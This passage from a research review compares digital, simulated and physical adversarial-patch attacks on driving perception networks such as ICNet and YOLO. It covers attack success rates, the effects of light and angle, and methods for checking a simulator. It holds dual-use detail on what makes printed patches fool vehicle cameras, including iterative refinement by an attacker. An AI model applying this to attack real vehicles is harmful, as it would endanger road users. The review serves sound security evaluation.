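The fixed-position patches were the most effective in photographs but had almost no effect in CARLA, so a researcher who tested only on photographs would have picked the wrong attack. The EoT patches lost at least three-quarters of their effect against ICNet and BiSeNet but very little against DDRNet. Even for a single network, the effect varied greatly by location. The patch optimised with exact positions lowered BiSeNet's score by 0.13 at one billboard and by 0.02 at each of the other two.

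Some of the loss probably comes from the way the patches were shown. A pasted patch takes up about 2% of the image in every photograph, while a billboard looks smaller from farther away. The pasted patch also hides part of the street. A random pattern alone lowered ICNet's score on photographs from 0.78 to 0.70, whereas random patterns on CARLA's billboards changed the networks' scores by 0.03 at most. The networks also differed, because the researchers had to retrain them on CARLA images.

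For the outdoor test, Nesti and colleagues collected 1,000 street images with an action camera on a car's dashboard. They used these to optimise another EoT patch against the original ICNet and printed it as a 1-by-2-metre poster. The optimised poster changed the labels over a significant area, while a random one did not. The effect stayed near the poster and weakened with distance from the camera. They illustrate this with a pair of images and give no score in the main paper.

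They conclude that these attacks are notably less effective in the real world. The attacks were less effective there than the pasted patches, but the evidence does not show that CARLA overstated the threat. In CARLA, the damage was also mostly confined to the area around the billboard, and ICNet's score fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. The real-world poster also had only about one-fourteenth of the billboard's area, so it would have to be 8 metres away to look as large as the billboard does at 30 metres.

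The attacks lost much of their effect between the photographs and CARLA, but nobody has measured how their effect changes between CARLA and the street. The researchers say they left this question to later work. They could answer it by printing one of the CARLA patches at full size, or by putting the printed pattern on a CARLA billboard of the same dimensions. Neither test would show how a car reacts, because these experiments score single images and involve no driving agent.

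### The same patch on paper and in software

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, kept much more the same between their digital and physical tests. They arranged a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket and a few other objects indoors, then tested the same patches on that scene, once printed on ordinary paper and once inserted into the camera image. They did not use a driving simulator, but they resized, rotated, brightened and recoloured the digital patch, as EoT usually does.

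They designed their main patch to suppress YOLOv3's detections without covering any object. They scored the detector by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports false ones. A low mAP therefore means the patch works.

Changes in size and rotation affected the two versions of the patch similarly. Both worked better as the patch grew, tolerated rotations of up to about 40 degrees around two axes, and failed beyond 20 degrees around the third. The digital patch was stronger throughout. Both versions had to be fairly close to an object to suppress its detection.

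Light was much harder to imitate. Schack and colleagues fixed the camera's exposure and varied the light in the room from 4 to 61 lux. The digital patch worked equally well at every light level, but when the image became overexposed, the detector did as well with the printed patch as with no patch.

Overexposure removes contrast. Suppose a dark part of the patch gives a pixel value of 0.5 and a light part gives 0.9, with a maximum of 1. If the light doubles, both parts reach 1 and the pattern disappears. A car's camera would normally shorten its exposure to compensate, but this takes time when the car leaves a tunnel. A sunlit poster in a dark street may also be overexposed even if the rest of the image is not.

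Coloured light caused the largest disagreement between the physical and software tests. Under a coloured lamp, the printed patch failed at hues from 200 to 300 degrees on the colour wheel, roughly blue to violet. When the researchers shifted the hue of the image in software instead, they found only slight disturbances, and at different hues.

They then trained a small neural network to find the brightness, contrast, saturation and hue settings that best imitated the lamp. In their example, the detector scored 0.4 under the real lamp and 0.14 in the imitation, so the digital test greatly overstated the patch's effectiveness. The example covers a single scene, and the network had only 23 training images, so a better imitation may be possible.

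The imitation probably failed because it shifted the hue of the whole image. Blue light makes the red parts of a patch almost black and leaves the blue parts bright, while a hue shift turns red into another colour without darkening it in the same way. A game engine multiplies the colour of each surface by the colour of the light, so it should avoid this error. The result is therefore stronger evidence against simple colour changes in EoT than against CARLA.

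The printed patches' effect also depended on their angle to the camera. Schack and colleagues tested a second patch, which covers part of an object to hide it from YOLOv5. When the patch faced the camera, it lowered the detector's confidence in the tennis racket from 0.92 to 0.13. Tilting the patch by 30 degrees around one axis raised the confidence to 0.60 in one direction and 0.77 in the other. Around another axis, the same tilt raised it only to 0.16 or 0.33. A single success rate averaged over all these angles would hide this variation, which matters for a car passing a sign at an angle.

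### Does the better digital patch also win physically?

A digital test may still identify the better of two patches even if it gives the wrong success rate. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* with patches that hide people from detectors. Their method groups neighbouring pixels into larger areas of even colour, so that the pattern is not lost when the patch looks small in the image.

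The digital test compared two new patches with an older one on photographs of people. YOLOv2's average precision fell from 100% without a patch to 25.0% with the older patch, and to 22.2% and 16.3% with the new ones. Random noise lowered it only to 92.2%.

The physical test used life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities in a laboratory with controlled lighting. Each patch appeared on a screen in front of the cut-outs, so the pose, position and light stayed the same when the patch changed. The cut-outs were filmed from 2 to 9 metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side, with a blank screen and random noise as controls.

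The new patches remained stronger at most distances and angles. This is evidence that a ranking from digital tests can also hold in physical ones, at least for patches made in similar ways. It doesn't show how much of the effect remained, because the digital score was average precision and the physical score was the detector's highest confidence. The physical results were also erratic, with a patch sometimes working much better or worse at the next distance. Showing the patches on a screen made the comparison fairer, but it meant that printed patches weren't tested.

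In digital tests, the patches optimised against YOLOv2 also weakened other detectors. One of the new patches reduced the average precision of the smallest YOLOv5 model to 27.5%. The researchers also ran physical tests on other detectors, but say the patches transferred too poorly for the results to be worth reporting.

An attacker may not know which network a car uses, so a patch that fools the network it was made for, equally well in simulation and when printed, could still fail against the car. Sato and colleagues' road patches were much less successful when moved between versions of OpenPilot. Testing a patch physically on a version it wasn't made for would mix this loss with any effect of printing and light. A fair comparison would use the car's actual network in the simulator too.

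### No successes in 21 attempts

A failed physical test does not prove that the simulation was wrong. Shrestha and colleagues predicted a success rate of 12.1% for a decal on a vehicle seen from almost directly above. They printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles, and took 24 pairs of photographs with and without it. They scaled down the distances to match the models, so the vehicles looked as large as real ones would from a drone.

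Three pairs corresponded to altitudes below the simulated range. In the other 21, the detector found the vehicle both with and without the decal. By the same calculation as for the stop-sign drives, zero successes in 21 independent attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3% at 95% confidence.

The predicted 12.1% lies just below this limit. If the physical rate were 12.1%, the chance of no success in 21 attempts would be 0.879^21, or about 6.7%. The result therefore weakly suggests a lower physical rate but doesn't rule out the prediction. It doesn't support it either, since a physical rate of zero would fit the data even better.

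The calculation treats the 21 pairs as independent, although they came from seven camera positions under different lighting. If camera position largely determines the outcome, there were in effect only seven attempts, and the upper limit rises to about 35%. Shrestha and colleagues allowed for this grouping when they analysed the detector's confidence. Confidence fell by 0.024 on average, but by only 0.003 when one camera position was excluded.

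In one of the three excluded pairs, the decal succeeded in lowering the detector's confidence, from 0.57 to 0.36. The researchers rightly excluded the pair based on its altitude rather than its outcome. Still, it shows that the decal could work from close up, where simulation also predicted the best results.

Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a rate of 12.1% from zero would take on the order of 100 usable pairs. Showing that the optimisation matters would take many more. Averaged over all views in the simulation, the optimised decal hid vehicles from the same detector in 5.1% of cases, and an ordinary decal of the same size did so in 3.4%. Detecting this difference with 80% probability would require roughly 2,000 independent photographs of each decal.

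The limit of 13.3% also applies only to small models photographed indoors and on a driveway. The models appear the same size in the image as real vehicles would, but they don't reproduce the look of full-size paintwork, the effect of the air between camera and vehicle, or the movement of a drone. The researchers warn against citing the figure as a limit for real vehicles outdoors. They cite two other studies of aerial detection in which attacks lost effectiveness in physical tests, and another, by Du and colleagues, in which patches on and near real cars still worked.

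### What each comparison kept the same

The comparisons vary widely in how directly they test a digital prediction:

| Comparison | Pattern | Network | Views | Physical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' *DeepBillboard* | Same | Same | Similar route, faster drive | Steering error 23% to 68% below prediction |
| Yuan and Zhang's AdvScene | Same | Same | Same camera positions | Close on average, below prediction beyond 3 metres |
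| Nesti and colleagues | New in each setting | Retrained for CARLA | Different | Local effect, without a published score |
| Schack and colleagues | Same | Same | Same scene | Weaker, especially in bright or coloured light |
| Bagley and colleagues | Same | Same | Different scenes | New patches still stronger in most cases |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Same | Same | Matched by scaling | No successes in 21 attempts, 12.1% predicted |

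Of these tests, only *DeepBillboard* used a moving car, and a person drove it. In none of them did the network control the steering or brakes both in simulation and in the physical test, so they compare how well the attacks change the network's output, not how they change the car's driving. Sato and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect on driving. Their printed one-twelfth-scale patch produced almost exactly the steering command they had predicted, but their camera was stationary.

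The comparisons that match simulation and reality most closely are also the least like driving. Yuan and Zhang photographed road signs and household objects, mostly from short range, and Schack and colleagues worked in a dim room. A better test would repeat their method at a roadside with a car's camera, and reproduce the same approach in CARLA.

### Do simulated weaknesses transfer reliably?

Fernandez and colleagues, who tested patches on vision-language driving models in CARLA, are much more confident about simulation. They write that weaknesses found in simulation "reliably transfer to physical systems", citing two earlier works.

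According to Bagley and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, showed that altered images could still work after being printed and photographed. Nesti and colleagues say it did not account for changes in viewpoint or lighting. The paper is good evidence that an adversarial pattern can survive printing, but it does not test whether an attack's success rate on a simulated street predicts its rate on a real one.

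The other is *PhysGAN*, by Kong and colleagues, a method for generating adversarial examples that withstand physical conditions in driving. A physical success with that method would show that some patterns can be made robust, but it would be little evidence about Fernandez and colleagues' patches, which they optimised by a different method against different networks and never printed. Two successful examples also can't establish reliability, which depends on how often simulated attacks fail when somebody builds them. Fernandez and colleagues say that CARLA cannot capture all real-world complexity, and they call for tests with physical displays on a closed course.

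*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* claims, more cautiously, that system-level results in the SVL simulator "can highly correlate" with results from the same setup in the physical world, and it cites two earlier works.

Success rates in a simulator can correlate highly with real ones and still be far too high. Suppose three patches succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of simulated drives, but in 20%, 15% and 10% of real ones. The correlation is perfect, although the simulator overstates every rate by a factor of four. Such a simulator would help in choosing a patch, but not in estimating the danger on real roads.

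The correlation may also hold for only part of the simulation. For example, SVL could accurately predict a car's braking distance but render a printed sign in the wrong colours. The researchers injected detection rates measured on printed signs instead of relying on SVL to render the attacked signs. Their study therefore supports combining physical perception tests with simulated driving, but it did not test how well SVL predicts a pattern's effect on a camera.

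### How a simulator can understate the danger

Most measured differences suggest that digital tests overstate how well attacks work. REAP, by Hingun and colleagues, found the same for road signs when it replaced synthetic images with realistic ones. But these differences mostly come from tests that used pasted patches or simple colour changes, and simulators don't necessarily err in the same direction.

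Yuan and Zhang found that, beyond 3 metres, their flat digital overlay underestimated the printed patch's success, while their digital reconstruction of the scene with the same patch overestimated it.

An error in the clean scene can also make an attack look weaker than it is. Suppose a real car's camera first detects an ordinary stop sign from 30 metres away, but the simulated camera is sharper and detects it from 45 metres. At 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. To keep the car from braking in time, the attacker has to hide the sign for 15 metres of driving on the road, but for 30 metres in the simulator. At 20 frames a second, that is about 22 frames on the road and 45 in the simulator.

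The same sharper camera also gives the network more detail of the patch, which may help the attack. The two effects can cancel, or either can be larger, depending on the pattern and the distance. Correcting only the patch's appearance may therefore make the prediction worse, so the simulated and real cameras should give matching results for the clean sign before anyone compares an attacked one.

CARLA's lighting can cause similar uncertainty. Wong and colleagues switched it off because it bleached their road patches. Leaving it on would have understated the attack if a real camera retains more colour than the bleached patches showed, but switching it off overstated the attack if a real camera retains less than the glowing patches showed. The simulated drives alone can't establish how much colour a real camera would retain, but a few photographs of a printed patch on asphalt would help considerably.

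An attacker may also learn from a failed physical test. Simulation studies usually fix the pattern and report its success rate, but an attacker with access to the road can photograph the print, correct its colours, choose a better place and try again. A failed first print is therefore a poor measure of what a patient attacker could achieve. Researchers who show only the best of several prints, however, would overstate the risk from a pattern used for the first time.

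### Connecting the simulator to a real vehicle

One way to reduce the guesswork is to replace parts of the simulation with real equipment. MetAdv, the CARLA platform by Liu and colleagues, supports three stages of this:

- In software-in-the-loop testing, the driving program, the vehicle and the street all run on computers.
- In hardware-in-the-loop testing, some real equipment joins the simulated drive. MetAdv uses a driving cockpit in which a person can interrupt the system.
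- In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the commands from the simulation go to a physical vehicle in a setting that reproduces the virtual one.

Liu and colleagues say their platform works with two small laboratory vehicles and several commercial cars, including the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y and the Xiaomi SU7. It also works with Apollo and OpenPilot. It can record the driver's eye movements, brain activity and takeovers from the system.

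Tests with a real vehicle would expose errors in the simulated steering, tyres and brakes. Suppose a false detection triggers braking at 36 km/h. The simulated car slows at once, but the real car's brakes take 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, so it travels 3 metres further before it begins to slow. That extra distance can determine whether the car stops before a line or whether it hits the vehicle ahead.

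Coupling a real car to a simulator is a weaker test of the adversarial pattern itself if the camera images are still synthetic. A real Tesla that follows commands based on CARLA's images is responding to simulated ink, light and lens effects. Testing the real effects requires the car's own camera to film a physical print or screen and the network to process that footage. The short description of MetAdv does not specify which camera images control the car in each test, so the use of a real car does not by itself show that an attack was physical.

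The number of takeovers depends on the driver as well as the attack. A test driver who expects an attack may intervene much sooner than an ordinary driver, and a cautious driver may take over even when the system would have recovered. It would help to compare drives with the optimised pattern, a random pattern and no pattern, without telling the driver which is which.

Liu and colleagues describe 23 digital and 10 physical attacks that the MetAdv platform can run, but give no success rates for either simulation or the real world. The platform could be used to compare the two, but that comparison has not yet been done.

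### Checking a simulator for one patch

A simulator can be useful for a particular test without reproducing everything. For example, to test whether a certain patch makes a certain car run a stop sign in 60% of approaches at 30 mph in dry daylight, the simulator must accurately model the sign, the patch, the camera, the driving software and the brakes under those conditions, but it doesn't need to render snow accurately.

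The experimenter first drives towards a real sign with no attack on it and towards its simulated copy, and compares how often the network detects each one at each distance. If the detection rates already differ, a simulated attack would start from the wrong baseline. Repeating the comparison with a random pattern on both signs shows whether the simulator reproduces the effect of covering part of the sign.

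The experimenter next tests the optimised patch, printed at full size for the road and rendered in the simulator with its measured colours. Because of the tracker, the experimenter should compare the longest runs of misses in the two settings and the distance at which each run ends, as well as the average detection rates. The road footage should also be filmed at driving speed, since a slow approach gives the network more frames that are nearly identical.

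A separate brake test on an empty track can check the car's stopping distance without a patch. After that, some complete drives have to combine the printed patch, real camera and real brakes, because errors that look harmless in separate tests may add up. A soft barrier or a marked line can stand in for traffic.

Complete drives are expensive, and a handful is too few to confirm a success rate. If the car runs the sign in 4 of 10 real drives, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 12% to 74%. That range includes the simulated 60%, but also rates at which the patch usually fails. Distinguishing a true rate of 40% from one of 60% with 80% probability would take about 95 independent drives in each setting.

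The separate checks make better use of a small budget because each approach to the sign yields hundreds of frames. But frames within an approach resemble one another, so the experimenter should vary the starting position, time of day and print between approaches, and calculate the uncertainty from the number of approaches. If the simulator passes these checks at noon, it is reasonable to use it for other speeds and starting positions in similar light. Night drives would need new measurements because headlights change the appearance of the sign and the patch differently.
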